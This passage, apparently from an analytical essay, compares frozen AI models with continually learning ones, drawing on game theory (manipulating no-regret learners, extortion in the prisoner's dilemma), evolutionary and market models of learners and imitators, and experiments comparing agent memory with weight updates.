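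With three actions it sometimes can. The following game is a version of Deng and colleagues' example, with the planner's payoff listed first in each cell and the learner's second.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The best fixed mixture earns the planner nothing. But suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner tends to choose the action that would have earned it the most so far. The planner plays Top for the first 500 rounds. Left looks slightly better than the alternatives, so the learner plays Left and the planner earns 0. After 500 rounds, Left would have earned the learner 5 points in total, Right 0 and Middle −500.

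The planner now switches to Bottom for the rest of the game. Left loses its small lead within about five rounds, and Right then has the best record. Middle is now the learner's best reply, but its very poor record from the first half keeps it behind until the very end. The learner therefore plays Right for nearly 500 rounds, and the planner earns 2 points in each of them, which averages about 1 point per round over the whole game.

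The learner ends with about zero points, as would any player who had chosen Middle or Right throughout. By the usual measure it has almost no regret, even though the planner has steered it throughout the game. The planner never reacts to anything. It follows a schedule that someone could have written before the game began, so a frozen program could play the same way.

A stricter kind of learner would avoid this. It compares its record with a single action for the whole game, but also checks whether another action would have been better in the rounds where it played Right. Middle would have been better by about 1 point each time. Researchers call this kind of shortfall swap regret, and Deng and colleagues proved that a learner with low swap regret can't lose more than the Stackelberg value allows. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) confirms that such learners cannot be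 manipulated in finite games where everyone knows the payoffs, but adds that the protection can take a very long time to become effective. Games with private information or several moves in sequence need even stronger conditions.

The planner also has to know what to commit to, and *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) studies a planner that has to discover this during play. In one family of games, the number of rounds it needs grows only moderately with the number of actions if the learner keeps its swap regret low, but exponentially if the learner goes by total past records. The second kind of learner is easier to exploit, but the planner takes longer to find out how it would respond to something new, because new evidence first has to outweigh the old. In large games, even a planner that knows all the payoffs may be unable to compute its best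 plan, a problem that *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) address.

A developer could test a model against simulated rivals before release and then freeze whatever strategy worked best. That would help only as long as the simulated rivals resemble the real ones.

### Extortion and how to resist it

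In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found an especially direct way to exploit a learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Press and Dyson proved that a player can force a fixed relationship between the two players' average scores by using a simple rule that depends only on the previous round, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains. With an extortion strategy, the relationship is

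$$s_X-1=\chi\,(s_Y-1),$$

where $s_X$ is the extorter's average score, $s_Y$ is the opponent's, and $\chi$ is greater than 1. The extorter gets $\chi$ times as much as the opponent of whatever they earn above the payoff for mutual defection. It can never do worse than the opponent, a property that *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* also points out.

For $\chi=3$, one such rule is to cooperate with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated last time, 1/2 if only the opponent defected, 7/26 if only the extorter defected, and never if both did. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 out of 11 rounds on average and scores 3.73 per round, while the opponent scores 1.91. The opponent would get only 1 by always defecting, so a learner that maximizes only its own score will move towards full cooperation. It then gets much less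 than the 3 points it would get from a fair partner.

The extorter's rule never changes, but its behaviour depends on what the opponent just did. A frozen AI model could follow a rule like this if its context included the last exchange.

An obvious reply to extortion is to refuse to give in. If the opponent always defects, it loses 0.91 points per round compared with full cooperation, but the extorter loses 2.73, so an extorter that can learn has good reason to offer better terms. *Outlearning extortioners* develops this into a class of "unbending" strategies. Against a fixed player who uses one of them, an extorter gets its highest score by becoming fair. So another fixed strategy can counter a fixed strategy that exploits learners, and it works because the extorter itself adapts.

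Whether people give in to extortion depends on the circumstances. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs that used either an extortionate or a generous strategy. Extortion earned more when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extorting programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. People may be less inclined to punish a machine, or may see that punishment won't change its behavior. A later paper, *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, found that extorters kept extorting despite punishment when there was a bonus for finishing ahead of their opponent.

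Extortion works badly once it becomes common. When two players use the rule above, eventually both defect in the same round. After that, neither cooperates again, and each gets 1 point per round. A population of extorters would therefore do much worse than a population of cooperators. An extorter does well only while it can find opponents who adapt to it.

### Fixed and learning sellers

Sellers who set prices by algorithm face a similar situation. If two shops sell the same product and customers buy from the cheaper one, each has a reason to undercut the other until almost no profit is left. Economists usually explain higher prices by saying that sellers threaten to punish anyone who undercuts them, or that they aren't pursuing profit very well.

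*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that a seller with a fixed pricing strategy can profit against a rival that keeps learning. In its model, the first seller uses a no-regret learning algorithm. A second seller then enters the market and sets prices without responding to the first, for instance by drawing them from a fixed distribution. The second seller can still earn a constant fraction of what a monopolist would earn. If the first seller's algorithm also keeps its swap regret low, the two strategies can be in equilibrium, meaning neither seller would gain by changing its own.

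A seller that ignores its rival can avoid being undercut every time by varying its price at random. Suppose one customer comes each day and will pay up to $1, prices are in whole cents, and the product costs nothing to make. A seller that always charges the same price sells nothing once its rival learns to charge a cent less. But suppose it charges $1 on a random half of days and 49 cents on the rest. The rival could charge 48 cents, sell every day, and earn 48 cents a day. It earns slightly more, an average of 49.5 cents a day, by charging 99 cents and selling only on the days when the first seller charges $1.

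The learner therefore settles on 99 cents. The fixed seller makes the sale whenever it charges 49 cents, so it averages 24.5 cents a day. It earns about half as much as the learner, whereas the bakery that refused to adapt earned twice as much as its rival. But both sellers earn far more than they would in a price war, and the learner has no reason to drive the fixed seller out by charging less. The customer pays 74 cents on average, when competition could have brought the price down to about a cent.

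## Can learners and non-learners coexist in the same market?

A fixed seller can survive against one learning rival because the rival responds to its prices. In a market with thousands of participants, a non-learner can survive even if no one responds to it in particular. Its survival depends on how the advantage of learning changes as more participants learn.

Suppose commuters can take either of two roads into a city, and every morning one of the roads is slow. Some people spend three minutes checking traffic reports, while others always take the same road. When hardly anyone checks, those who do save 12 minutes. As more people check, the clear road fills up, and if everyone checked, nobody would save any time.

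Let $s$ be the share of people who check. If the saving falls steadily as $s$ rises, each of them saves $g(1-s)$ hours and spends $c$ hours checking, with $g=0.2$ and $c=0.05$. The shares settle where the saving equals the cost:

$$g(1-s)=c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=1-\frac{c}{g}=0.75.$$

A quarter of commuters therefore never check, and unlike the mixture of plants, this split returns after a disturbance. If 90% checked, each of them would save only 1.2 minutes for three minutes of effort, so some would stop. If half checked, each of them would save six minutes, so more commuters would start.

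The result depends on the advantage shrinking as more people check. If checking always saved 12 minutes, everyone would end up doing it. If the saving grew with the share of people who check, as it might for a product that improves with use, it would be $gs$. Checking would then die out if it started below a tipping point of 25% and spread to everyone if it started above.

Crowding can also eliminate mediocre learners. *Limited resources and evolutionary learning may help to understand the mistimed reproduction* (Campos, Llebot and Méndez, 2008) simulates 2,001 agents that repeatedly choose between two options, one with more room than the other. Which option is larger changes at random. Young agents stick to one option until they learn, and from then on they always choose the larger one. Agents in the option that is less crowded relative to its room may have offspring, which learn about as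 fast as their parent.

Learning disappeared when the options were nearly equal in size, and fast learners took over when one was far larger. Over a wide range in between, the fastest learners persisted alongside agents that hardly ever learned, while those that learned at middling speeds died out. If the larger option has room for 80% of agents, it becomes overcrowded once more than 60% have learned, because half of the others are there too, and every learner then loses in the same round. Campos and colleagues got similar results with many variations of the rules, but they acknowledged that there was no evidence yet from real animals.

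### Copying those who learn

Non-learners can also survive by copying what learners discover. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined a species in which some individuals give up some fitness to find out which of two behaviours suits their surroundings. The others copy a random member of the previous generation without that loss. In each generation, the surroundings are reset at random with probability $u$, after which the two behaviours are equally likely to be right.

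While copiers are rare, nearly all of them copy someone who learned only a generation ago. When nearly everyone copies, a behaviour may have passed through many generations since anyone checked it. If learning uses up a fraction $c$ of the benefit of being right rather than guessing, the share of copiers settles at

$$1-\frac{u(1-c)}{(1-u)\,c}.$$

Copiers make up 89% of the population when a reshuffle occurs in one generation out of ten and learning uses up half the benefit. One learner in nine is enough to keep the copied information reasonably up to date. Copiers still make up 56% in the harsher case that Rogers plotted, where a reshuffle occurs in 80% of generations and learning uses up 90% of the benefit.

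Copying spreads because the first copiers do better than learners, and it keeps spreading until the two do equally well. Since a learner's success doesn't depend on how many others copy, the population is then no better off than if copying had never evolved.

Later models avoid this result by having individuals copy first and learn for themselves only if the copied behaviour is wrong. In the example with $u=0.1$ and $c=0.5$, suppose everyone does this and can check a behaviour for free before acting on it. The copied behaviour is wrong only 5% of the time, so learning uses up 2.5% of the benefit on average instead of 50%. A pure copier in this population would get 90% of the benefit, compared with 97.5% for those who check. Pure copiers would therefore die out unless checking used up more than 7.5% of the benefit.

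A frozen language model resembles a copier, since it gets most of its knowledge from text by people who found things out for themselves. It can do well as long as enough people keep finding things out and new releases pick up what they write. If models wrote most of the new text without checking anything, the next release would inherit older information, as happens in a population with too many copiers.

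### Paying for information

Markets can spread information even when nobody deliberately copies anyone. A trader who learns that a company will do well buys its shares, which pushes up the price. Others who see the rise can infer that somebody probably has good news. They can't be sure, because the price also moves with unrelated changes in the supply of shares, which economists call noise.

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models traders who either pay for information about a risky asset or rely on its price. As more traders pay, the price reveals more of what they know, and each informed trader has fewer uninformed ones to profit from. The proportion of informed traders settles where both groups do equally well after the cost of information.

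Let $\rho^2$ be the fraction of the variation in the informed traders' information that the price reveals. When both groups are present, the fraction that stays hidden is

$$1-\rho^2=\frac{e^{2ac}-1}{n},$$

where $a$ measures how much traders dislike risk, $c$ is the cost of information, and $n$ compares the part of the asset's return that traders can find out about with the part that nobody can predict. With $a=1$, $n=1$ and $c=0.05$, about 11% stays hidden. If the cost doubles, 22% does.

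Noise, meaning the swings in supply, determines how many traders pay for information, even though it does not appear in this formula. Suppose 29% of traders pay. If the swings double, 58% pay, and the price reveals exactly as much as before. If the swings grow to three and a half times their original size, everyone pays and no uninformed traders remain. Informed traders can therefore drive out uninformed ones, but only when prices are too noisy to reveal much for free.

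At the other extreme, without noise, the price would reveal everything and nobody would pay for information. But then the price would have no information to reveal, so someone would gain by paying. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that no equilibrium exists in this case.

The uninformed traders still have to know how prices relate to returns. Once they do, they need only a fixed rule for how much to buy at each price. A frozen system with such a rule could use new information every day by reading the latest price, but the rule would be wrong if supply became noisier.

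### Cheap imitators

In 1980 John Conlisk applied similar reasoning to firms that either pay to work out the best decision or imitate others cheaply. Milton Friedman had argued that competition would eliminate firms that did not behave as if they maximized profit. Competition need not eliminate such firms if working out the best decision is expensive.

In a simple version, the best price for a product drifts each month by a random amount with variance $v$. Optimizers pay $c$ to find the best price. Each imitator copies the price that a randomly chosen firm charged last month. A firm loses the square of the gap between its price and the best one. If a share $s$ of firms optimize, the price an imitator copies is on average $1/s$ months out of date, so its expected loss is $v/s$. Optimizers and imitators do equally well when $s=v/c$. If optimizing costs four times the variance, a quarter of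 firms optimize, and if the variance then doubles, half do.

Coexistence depends heavily on the cost of sophistication, which can eliminate the sophisticated type altogether if it is high enough. In *Learning with Heterogeneous Expectations in an Evolutionary World*, everyone eventually adopts the simpler of two forecasting rules if the more advanced one is expensive enough. Sethi and Franke (1995) found in *Behavioural Heterogeneity under Evolutionary Pressure* that cheap optimization favoured sophisticated firms in a model where each firm's best output depends on what the others produce.

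Imitators can earn more than optimizers even when optimizing is free. *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly* (Schipper, 2005) models firms that choose how much of the same good to produce. Imitators copy the output of the previous round's most profitable firm, while optimizers choose the best reply to their rivals' previous output. In the long run, every imitator earns more than every optimizer because optimizers, like the second bakery, cut back when others produce a lot. Schipper had set out to prove Friedman's conjecture but concluded that it was false in this model.

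Demand and costs are constant in that model, so copying past success is unusually safe. *Imitators and Optimizers in a Changing Environment* finds that an optimizer does better if the environment changes by large amounts or if firms have little effect on one another. Conlisk's survey of the field, *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), concludes that simpler agents may "disappear, dominate, or coexist", depending on the circumstances.

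### Shares that never settle

Two types can also coexist without ever reaching stable shares. In the main example in *A Rational Route to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1997), producers must decide how much to make before they know the price. They can pay for an accurate forecast or assume for free that the last price will continue.

Suppose they are farmers, and that when they use free forecasts, any error in the price grows by half each season and changes direction. If the price is 10 cents too high, they all plant too much, and next season's price is 15 cents too low. They then plant too little, and the price is 23 cents too high. Over the next three seasons, it is 34 cents too low, 51 cents too high and 76 cents too low.

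If an accurate forecast pays for itself only when the price moves by more than $1.15 between seasons, it isn't worth buying until that last jump of $1.27. Everyone then buys one, and the price returns to normal. The forecast then no longer seems worth the money, so everyone goes back to the free method. The next small disturbance starts the process again.

The swings would die away if at least a sixth of the farmers kept buying forecasts in calm seasons. They continue because each farmer switches to whichever method was more profitable last time. Brock and Hommes showed that when the market is unstable and accurate forecasts are expensive, a strong enough tendency to switch makes prices chaotic. Brock, Dindo and Hommes (2006) point out in *Adaptive rational equilibrium with forward looking agents* that the farmers in the original model judge the two methods only by past profits.

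The free method is a simple way of adapting, since the forecast changes every season. A farmer who always expected the normal price would do better and pay nothing to forecast, and if all farmers did this, prices would stop swinging. The least adaptive method does best in this example, but only because the normal price never changes and the farmer already knows it.

### Being right from the start

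A fixed type that already plays the right strategy has no need to learn. According to Schipper, the economist Dale Stahl showed in 1993 that simple players may never die out, and that clever ones may disappear if being clever reduces their payoff at all. In a game with one best strategy, a simple player who happens to have it earns as much as a player who works it out. If working it out lowers a clever player's growth by 1% per generation, clever players who start as 99% of the population fall below 1% after a little over 900 generations. Simple players with the wrong strategy die out much sooner, so cleverness may be useful only early on.

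Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, reached a related result for traders with different beliefs in complete markets, where people can trade on every possible outcome. If traders are equally patient, these markets favour those who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and whose initial beliefs allow for the truth. Among those traders, the markets favour the ones with fewer unknown quantities to estimate, and a trader who starts with the correct probabilities has none.

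Suppose an event happens in 60% of rounds, and two traders split all their money between it happening and not happening, in proportion to the probabilities they believe, as Kelly's gamblers do. One trader always believes the probability is 60%. The other starts with every probability equally likely and learns from each result. If they begin with equal wealth and trade only with each other, the learner typically has 11% of their combined wealth after 100 rounds and about 1% after 10,000. The learner's estimates become very accurate, but it never wins back the money it lost through its early mistakes. No crowding effect helps it, so its share keeps falling.

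A trader with a fixed, wrong belief eventually does far worse than a learner. One who always believes 50% falls behind the correct trader by about 2% per round, indefinitely. But if this trader and the learner start with equal wealth, the trader is still slightly richer after 100 rounds, and the learner overtakes it only after about 105. After 1,000 rounds, the trader has almost nothing. A frozen model that is roughly right could similarly stay ahead of a learner for a while, and a developer that replaced it in time would avoid the later losses.

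These results depend heavily on the market. A trader who saves more can outlast one with better beliefs. Blume and Easley also show that if people cannot trade on some outcomes, as in most real markets, selection need not favour accurate beliefs. They later found that traders can meet the earlier conditions for survival and still disappear.

### A steady supply of new situations

The probability of the event in the betting example never changes. In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, Nikolaus Robalino and Arthur Robson (2016) instead studied a world in which new situations keep appearing. Players in their model take turns in games whose possible outcomes come from a growing set. Less sophisticated players must learn how to play each game separately. More sophisticated players learn what other players want and use that knowledge in games they have never seen.

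The difference grows quickly with the number of outcomes. With 10 possible outcomes, a game with four endings can take 10,000 forms, but there are only 45 pairs of outcomes to rank. An eleventh outcome adds 4,641 games but only 10 pairs. A player who knows everyone's preferences can therefore keep up with new outcomes that arrive far too fast for someone who learns game by game. Robalino and Robson proved that the sophisticated type has a clear advantage when outcomes arrive at such a rate, even if its abilities slightly lower its payoff.

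The result shows that when much is new, applying old knowledge to new cases is better than learning a separate lesson for each. It does not show that fixed types lose to learning ones, because both types in this model learn. A frozen AI model with good general knowledge might therefore do better than one that updates its weights but learns only narrow lessons. The frozen model would still need a way to find out what people think of an outcome that did not exist when it was trained.

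### Firms that resist change

Firms can learn, but reorganizing is risky. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that selection tends to favour firms that change slowly. Customers, investors and employees value organizations that deliver consistent quality and can account for their decisions. This requires stable routines, which also make a firm hard to change.

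Hannan and Freeman distinguished a firm's core features (its mission, authority structure, basic technology and marketing strategy) from its less central ones. Changing any core feature disrupts established routines, so for a time the firm is as likely to fail as a much younger one. Whether a firm counts as inert depends on how fast its market changes. A company that takes five years to reorganize may be flexible enough in a market that changes every 20 years but far too slow in one that changes every two.

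The risk of reorganizing can outweigh a real improvement for a long time. Suppose 5% of firms fail every year, and a reorganization raises the rate to 15% for two years and then lowers it permanently to 3%. A group of firms that reorganized would take almost 13 years to have more survivors than an identical group that did not, and it would never catch up if its firms had to reorganize every 10 years.

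Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett tested the theory in 1993 on 1,011 Finnish newspapers that existed between 1771 and 1963. After a newspaper made a major change, its risk of failure rose immediately, then declined over time. The initial rise was larger for older newspapers, which fits the idea that they had more established routines to disrupt.

In a 1992 study of California savings and loan associations, Heather Haveman found that change could also help. After deregulation and volatile interest rates transformed the industry, associations that moved into new lines of business could improve their performance and chances of survival, especially if the new business built on what they already did well.

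Both studies are observational, so firms that changed may have differed from the start. For example, a newspaper that was losing readers may have been more likely both to change its content and to close. Neither study establishes that customers rewarded reliability. The two results are still compatible with Hannan and Freeman's argument, because Haveman's associations faced an unusually large change and the newspapers mostly did not.

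An AI system's closest equivalent to a firm's core is probably the weights that all its users rely on. Customers who lock in one version of a model already show some demand for stability. But a developer can test a new model while the old one keeps running, whereas a newspaper cannot easily try a new editorial line without its readers noticing. That makes replacing a model less risky than reorganizing a firm, at least when the developer keeps the old model available.

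### When every copy learns at once

Most of these models assume that each participant does its own learning. If a thousand cars could share the result of one driver's three-minute check, the check would take less than a fifth of a second per car. With the same benefits as before, the share of commuters who don't check would fall from 25% to 0.025%. Copies of an AI model can share lessons in the same way, so the effort of learning protects frozen rivals much less than it protects imitators in Conlisk's model.

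The models also assume that each participant is too small to affect the others. Suppose one company operates 40% of the cars, all the other drivers already check the reports, and checking is free for the company. If one of its cars started checking, that car would save almost five minutes, but if all of them did, none would save any time. Among the ways to split the reports, giving them to half of the company's cars would save the most time in total. Sending its cars along different roads would save even more. So where learning becomes less useful as more systems do it, a large developer may have reason to withhold new information from some of its own copies, even when sharing it is free.

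Crowding matters in trading, advertising auctions and other activities where success depends on doing what others are not. It matters much less in programming, since a correct bug fix still works if every other programmer has it too. In programming, the advantage of learning need not fall as more systems learn, and when copies of a system share what they learn, each copy needs few resources for learning. A frozen system would then need some other advantage to keep its market share. It might be more reliable, for example, because copies that share lessons also share bad ones.

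If a learning system finds a better way to do a task, its developer can also keep the improvement private, sharing it with all the system's copies but no one else. Developers of frozen rivals then have to discover it themselves or infer it from something public, such as the learning system's answers. In contrast, Rogers's copiers can observe anyone in the previous generation, and the uninformed traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model can see the price.

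## How far can memory and tools take a model whose weights stay fixed?

A frozen model can keep up with some of what its rivals learn by writing things down and reading them before later tasks.

### How a fixed model adapts

The simplest method is to put examples in the context. If the context contains three invoices, each with the ledger entry that a firm's accountant wrote for it, the model will usually write the entry for a fourth in the same style. As the model reads, it computes numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) and stores them for use in processing later tokens. This store, called the KV cache, works as a short-term memory and disappears when the conversation ends.

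In retrieval, a search program finds the passages that best match a request and pastes them into the context, so a model can answer questions about a policy that the firm adopted yesterday. Retrieval alone keeps no record of how the task went. To keep one, the model has to write notes at the end of a session and read them in a later one. It can also store skills. For example, an agent that has worked out how to turn bank statements into a spreadsheet can save the script, with instructions, and run it next time.

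*Memento-Skills* separates the fixed part of such an agent from the part that changes. The chance that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ is in effect

$$\pi(a\mid s,M_t)=\sum_{c\in M_t}\mu(c\mid s,M_t)\,p_{\text{LLM}}(a\mid s,c),$$

where $M_t$ is the memory at time $t$, $\mu$ is the chance of retrieving entry $c$, and $p_{\text{LLM}}$ is the model's response to that entry. Only $p_{\text{LLM}}$ is fixed. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time with the right note and 30% of the time with any other. If it retrieves the right note 80% of the time, it succeeds in 78% of cases. Better search could raise that to 90% but no further, because the rest depends on the model's ability to follow the note.

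Programs can also rewrite a model's instructions after failures. The agent attempts a batch of tasks, a language model reads the failures and proposes a change to the instructions, and the program keeps the change only if it raises the score on a separate set of tasks. This is much like training, except that it produces a page of text that a person can read.

### Three sessions at a bank

Suppose a bank's support agent starts with an empty memory. In its first session, it helps a customer who has lost a card in Lisbon. The agent orders a replacement to the customer's home address, but the customer is still abroad. A supervisor later sends the correct steps, and the agent saves the rule that when a customer loses a card abroad, it should issue a virtual card before ordering a replacement. It discards the rest of the conversation, including two searches that found nothing useful.

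In the second session, a thief in Rome has stolen another customer's bag. The agent finds its rule and handles the case correctly, but it repeats one of the useless searches because the rule does not mention them. The third customer also lost a card abroad but is already home. The agent follows the rule and issues a virtual card that the customer does not need. After another correction, it adds an exception to the rule.

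The agent now handles lost cards better, but if the bank deletes the file, the fourth session will start like the first. *Why We Need Continual Learning* (Aubakirova and Bornstein, 2026) compares language models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on tattoos and Polaroids.

Summarising a long context to make room, known as compaction, also loses information. *Learning on the Job* cites research by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped some constraints on the agent's behaviour.

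### Notes against weight updates

*Learning on the Job* tested a similar agent on 97 simulated banking tasks. The agent could already search about 700 policy documents, so any gain had to come from memories of its own work. It attempted each task four times and was told after each attempt whether it had succeeded. In one version, it also received the correct series of actions after a failure. It could save a rule only after the conversation ended, which kept it from storing confident mistakes partway through.

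Without memory, the open-weight model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. Memory raised this to 10.3% when the model was told only whether it had succeeded, and to 17.0% when it also received corrections. With memory and corrections, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, improved from 24.8% to 39.7%. It solved 26 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth.

These gains came from repeating the same tasks, though the agent could not simply replay an answer because the simulated customer varied what it said. The agent's first attempts at later tasks went about as well as they did without memory, even though its memory by then held lessons from most of the other tasks. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that notes help with unfamiliar situations. The researchers suspect that the tasks had too little in common for the lessons to carry over.

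Sonnet 5 failed 49 tasks even on its fourth attempt, although it had received the correct actions after every earlier failure. Models evidently face obstacles besides finding the right text. In earlier tests on the same benchmark, researchers put the crucial documents in the prompt, and the best models still solved only about 40% of the tasks.

A model can gain more from a stronger model's notes than from its own. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it used the rules that Sonnet 5 had saved. However, the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each version only once. The feedback in their tests was also always correct, which a real bank's would not be. ReasoningBank, an earlier system they describe, instead relies on a language model to judge whether each attempt succeeded.

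*Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* (Bi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared memory directly with weight updates. It tested a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on three kinds of simulated task in turn: science experiments, household chores and online shopping. One version read summaries of expert demonstrations while it worked, another trained on the demonstrations, and a third did both. Their scores out of 100 after all three stages were as follows:

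| | Science | Chores | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 37.6 | 44.5 | 45.7 |
| Memory only | 39.4 | 47.1 | 43.4 |
| Weight updates only | 24.6 | 69.3 | 58.7 |
| Both | 52.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 |

The model learned far more from weight updates than from memory, but the updates also made it forget. Its science score was 54.0 just after it trained on science and fell to 22.2 after it trained on chores. Memory alone caused little forgetting but also little improvement, and it made the model slightly worse at shopping. The version with both had the best balance of learning and retention, but it also rehearsed old examples during training, unlike the version with only weight updates. The rehearsal may explain much of its better retention.

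Other comparisons favour memory. The model that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested got most of its improvement from records in its context. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a 2025 benchmark on which external memory beat weight updates and forgetting grew as interactions lengthened. The survey also points out that people can inspect a note and undo it, whereas a change to the weights leaves no record of what it overwrote.

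One plausible reason for the disagreement is that the models lacked different things. The banking agent mostly lacked information about the bank's rules. The science tasks required a small model to carry out a long series of actions, and a summary of an expert's strategy was apparently not enough. Bi and colleagues trained their combined version to follow such summaries, and a developer could do some of that training before freezing a model.

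### The saxophone argument

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that notes can ever be enough. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagines a line of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each one tries to play it, writes notes for the next student and leaves. Patel argues that however long the line is, nobody will write notes that let a beginner play well on the first attempt. According to Transformer, the OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever agrees that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck.

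Patel's saxophone example is convincing about saxophones because playing one takes fine control of breath and fingers, which is hard to put into words. But a frozen model already has the basic skills for most of its work. It is often more like an experienced saxophonist who needs to know what tonight's audience likes, which can be written in a note. Patel's case is stronger for knowledge that people pick up on the job without writing it down, such as how colleagues work together and what tends to go wrong.

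In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel also considers keeping everything in the context, which takes a lot of computer memory. Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, stores 320 kilobytes in its KV cache for every token in its context. Training compressed 15 trillion tokens into 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, or about 0.075 bits per token. The KV cache therefore uses about 35 million times as much memory per token as the weights do.

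At that rate, a million-token context takes up 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's weights. An hour of video takes about a million tokens, so a recording of six months at work, or roughly 1,000 hours, would need 320 terabytes. Newer designs compress the cache, and Patel does not think architecture is the main obstacle.

A more fundamental objection is that a model with fixed weights can only recombine concepts it already has, however much text it reads. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a LessWrong essay, illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a developer removes all linear algebra from a model's training data, then puts several linear algebra textbooks in its context. The essay predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books.

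The reasoning is that a model processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Someone who wants to understand eigenvectors must first understand matrices and matrix multiplication. They can spend a week on each idea, and their brain changes as they learn. The model has to get from unfamiliar terms to a useful next word in a single pass, and its weights are the same on the next pass.

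One reply is that the model can write down what it has understood. On this view, a good explanation gives the early layers a better starting point on later passes, so the cache can serve much the same purpose as updated weights. The other side answers that such an explanation is just more textbook material, and that no textbook could make eigenvectors clear in one pass. Nobody had run the experiment, but both sides expected the models of the time to fail the test. They disagreed about whether further training would fix this.

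Supporters of the essay's view also cited mathematicians who thought that models had not come up with useful new concepts. Since then, models have settled mathematical questions open for decades, so recombining known concepts can evidently solve hard problems. But these results do not establish that a model could learn a whole new field from its context, because a new proof may need only concepts from the training data.

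### Better notes and longer contexts

Patel has complained that a model helping with an essay makes poor suggestions until it has seen a few rewritten paragraphs, then loses this sense of style when the session ends. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that Patel could collect examples of such rewrites and put them in the context from the start.

*When Memories Get Good*, another LessWrong essay, extends this idea to a whole job. Suppose a model can read a million tokens at once and needs half of that space for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and saves 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then there may be a new release that can take over the notes and compress them. If the model instead saves only 1,000 tokens a day and keeps the details in files it can look up, the space lasts 500 days.

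Writing useful notes is hard, because the model has to predict what information a fresh copy of itself will lack. The essay suggests training models to do this by scoring them on how well later copies perform using their notes, with a penalty for long notes. Some of the later tasks should be unrelated to the notes, so that models also learn when to ignore them. The essay presents this as an untested sketch.

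Context windows could also grow. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports growth of 30 times a year. At that rate, a window of a million tokens would grow in about two years to a billion, enough for Patel's six months of video. But models tend to perform worse when the context is very long. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel that this can happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than its users need.

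Commercial practice in late 2026 fits the optimistic reply fairly well. Products such as Copilot combine fixed models with notes, and developers release new models every few months. This is good evidence that notes are useful, but weaker evidence that they work as well as learning in the weights, because customers can't yet get that alternative with the leading general-purpose models.

### The big world hypothesis

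Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and his former student Khurram Javed have a more general reason to think that learning should never stop. Their big world hypothesis, quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that in many problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment".

Suppose a city has 100 districts of ten streets each, and a courier who can remember only ten streets works in one district for 30 days before moving to the next. A courier who learns ten streets and then stops knows the way on 1% of days. One who spends the first day in each district learning its streets, and forgets the previous district's, knows the way on 29 days out of 30. Although the city never changes, the second courier does better by learning the streets needed for the current district.

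In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Javed accepts that new context changes a model's state but insists that its weights must also be able to change. People who lose the sense of where their limbs are cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Sutton and Javed also have a commercial interest in the argument, because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning.

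*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts their view with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which holds that neural networks converge on the same simple description of reality as they get bigger. If so, a large enough model could handle new situations without further learning. The two ideas conflict less than they seem to, since a model could understand how cities work in general and still need to find out which street closed this morning.

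### What the formal versions prove

Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, describe an agent that tries to predict its next observation. At time $t$ it has a state $U_t$, which it computes from its previous state and its latest observation. Its capacity $c$ limits how much information the state can contain about the history $H_t$ of everything it has observed:

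$$I(H_t;U_t)\le c.$$

They proved that such an agent's errors have two sources. It may forget something that would have been useful later, or it may fail to take in something useful from a new observation, which they call implasticity. Suppose the agent's state stops changing, but each observation $X_{t+1}$ still contains information about the future that the state lacks. Then

$$I(X_{t+1};X_{t+2:\infty}\mid U_{t+1})>0,$$

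which means that the agent keeps missing useful information.

This does not prove that a learner would do better, because a learner with the same capacity also makes errors. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that in some environments an agent loses nothing by ignoring new information, because it would have to forget something equally useful to make room. This would be true of the courier if the district changed at random every day. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat the need for endless learning as a property that a good test environment should have, but a particular job may or may not have it.

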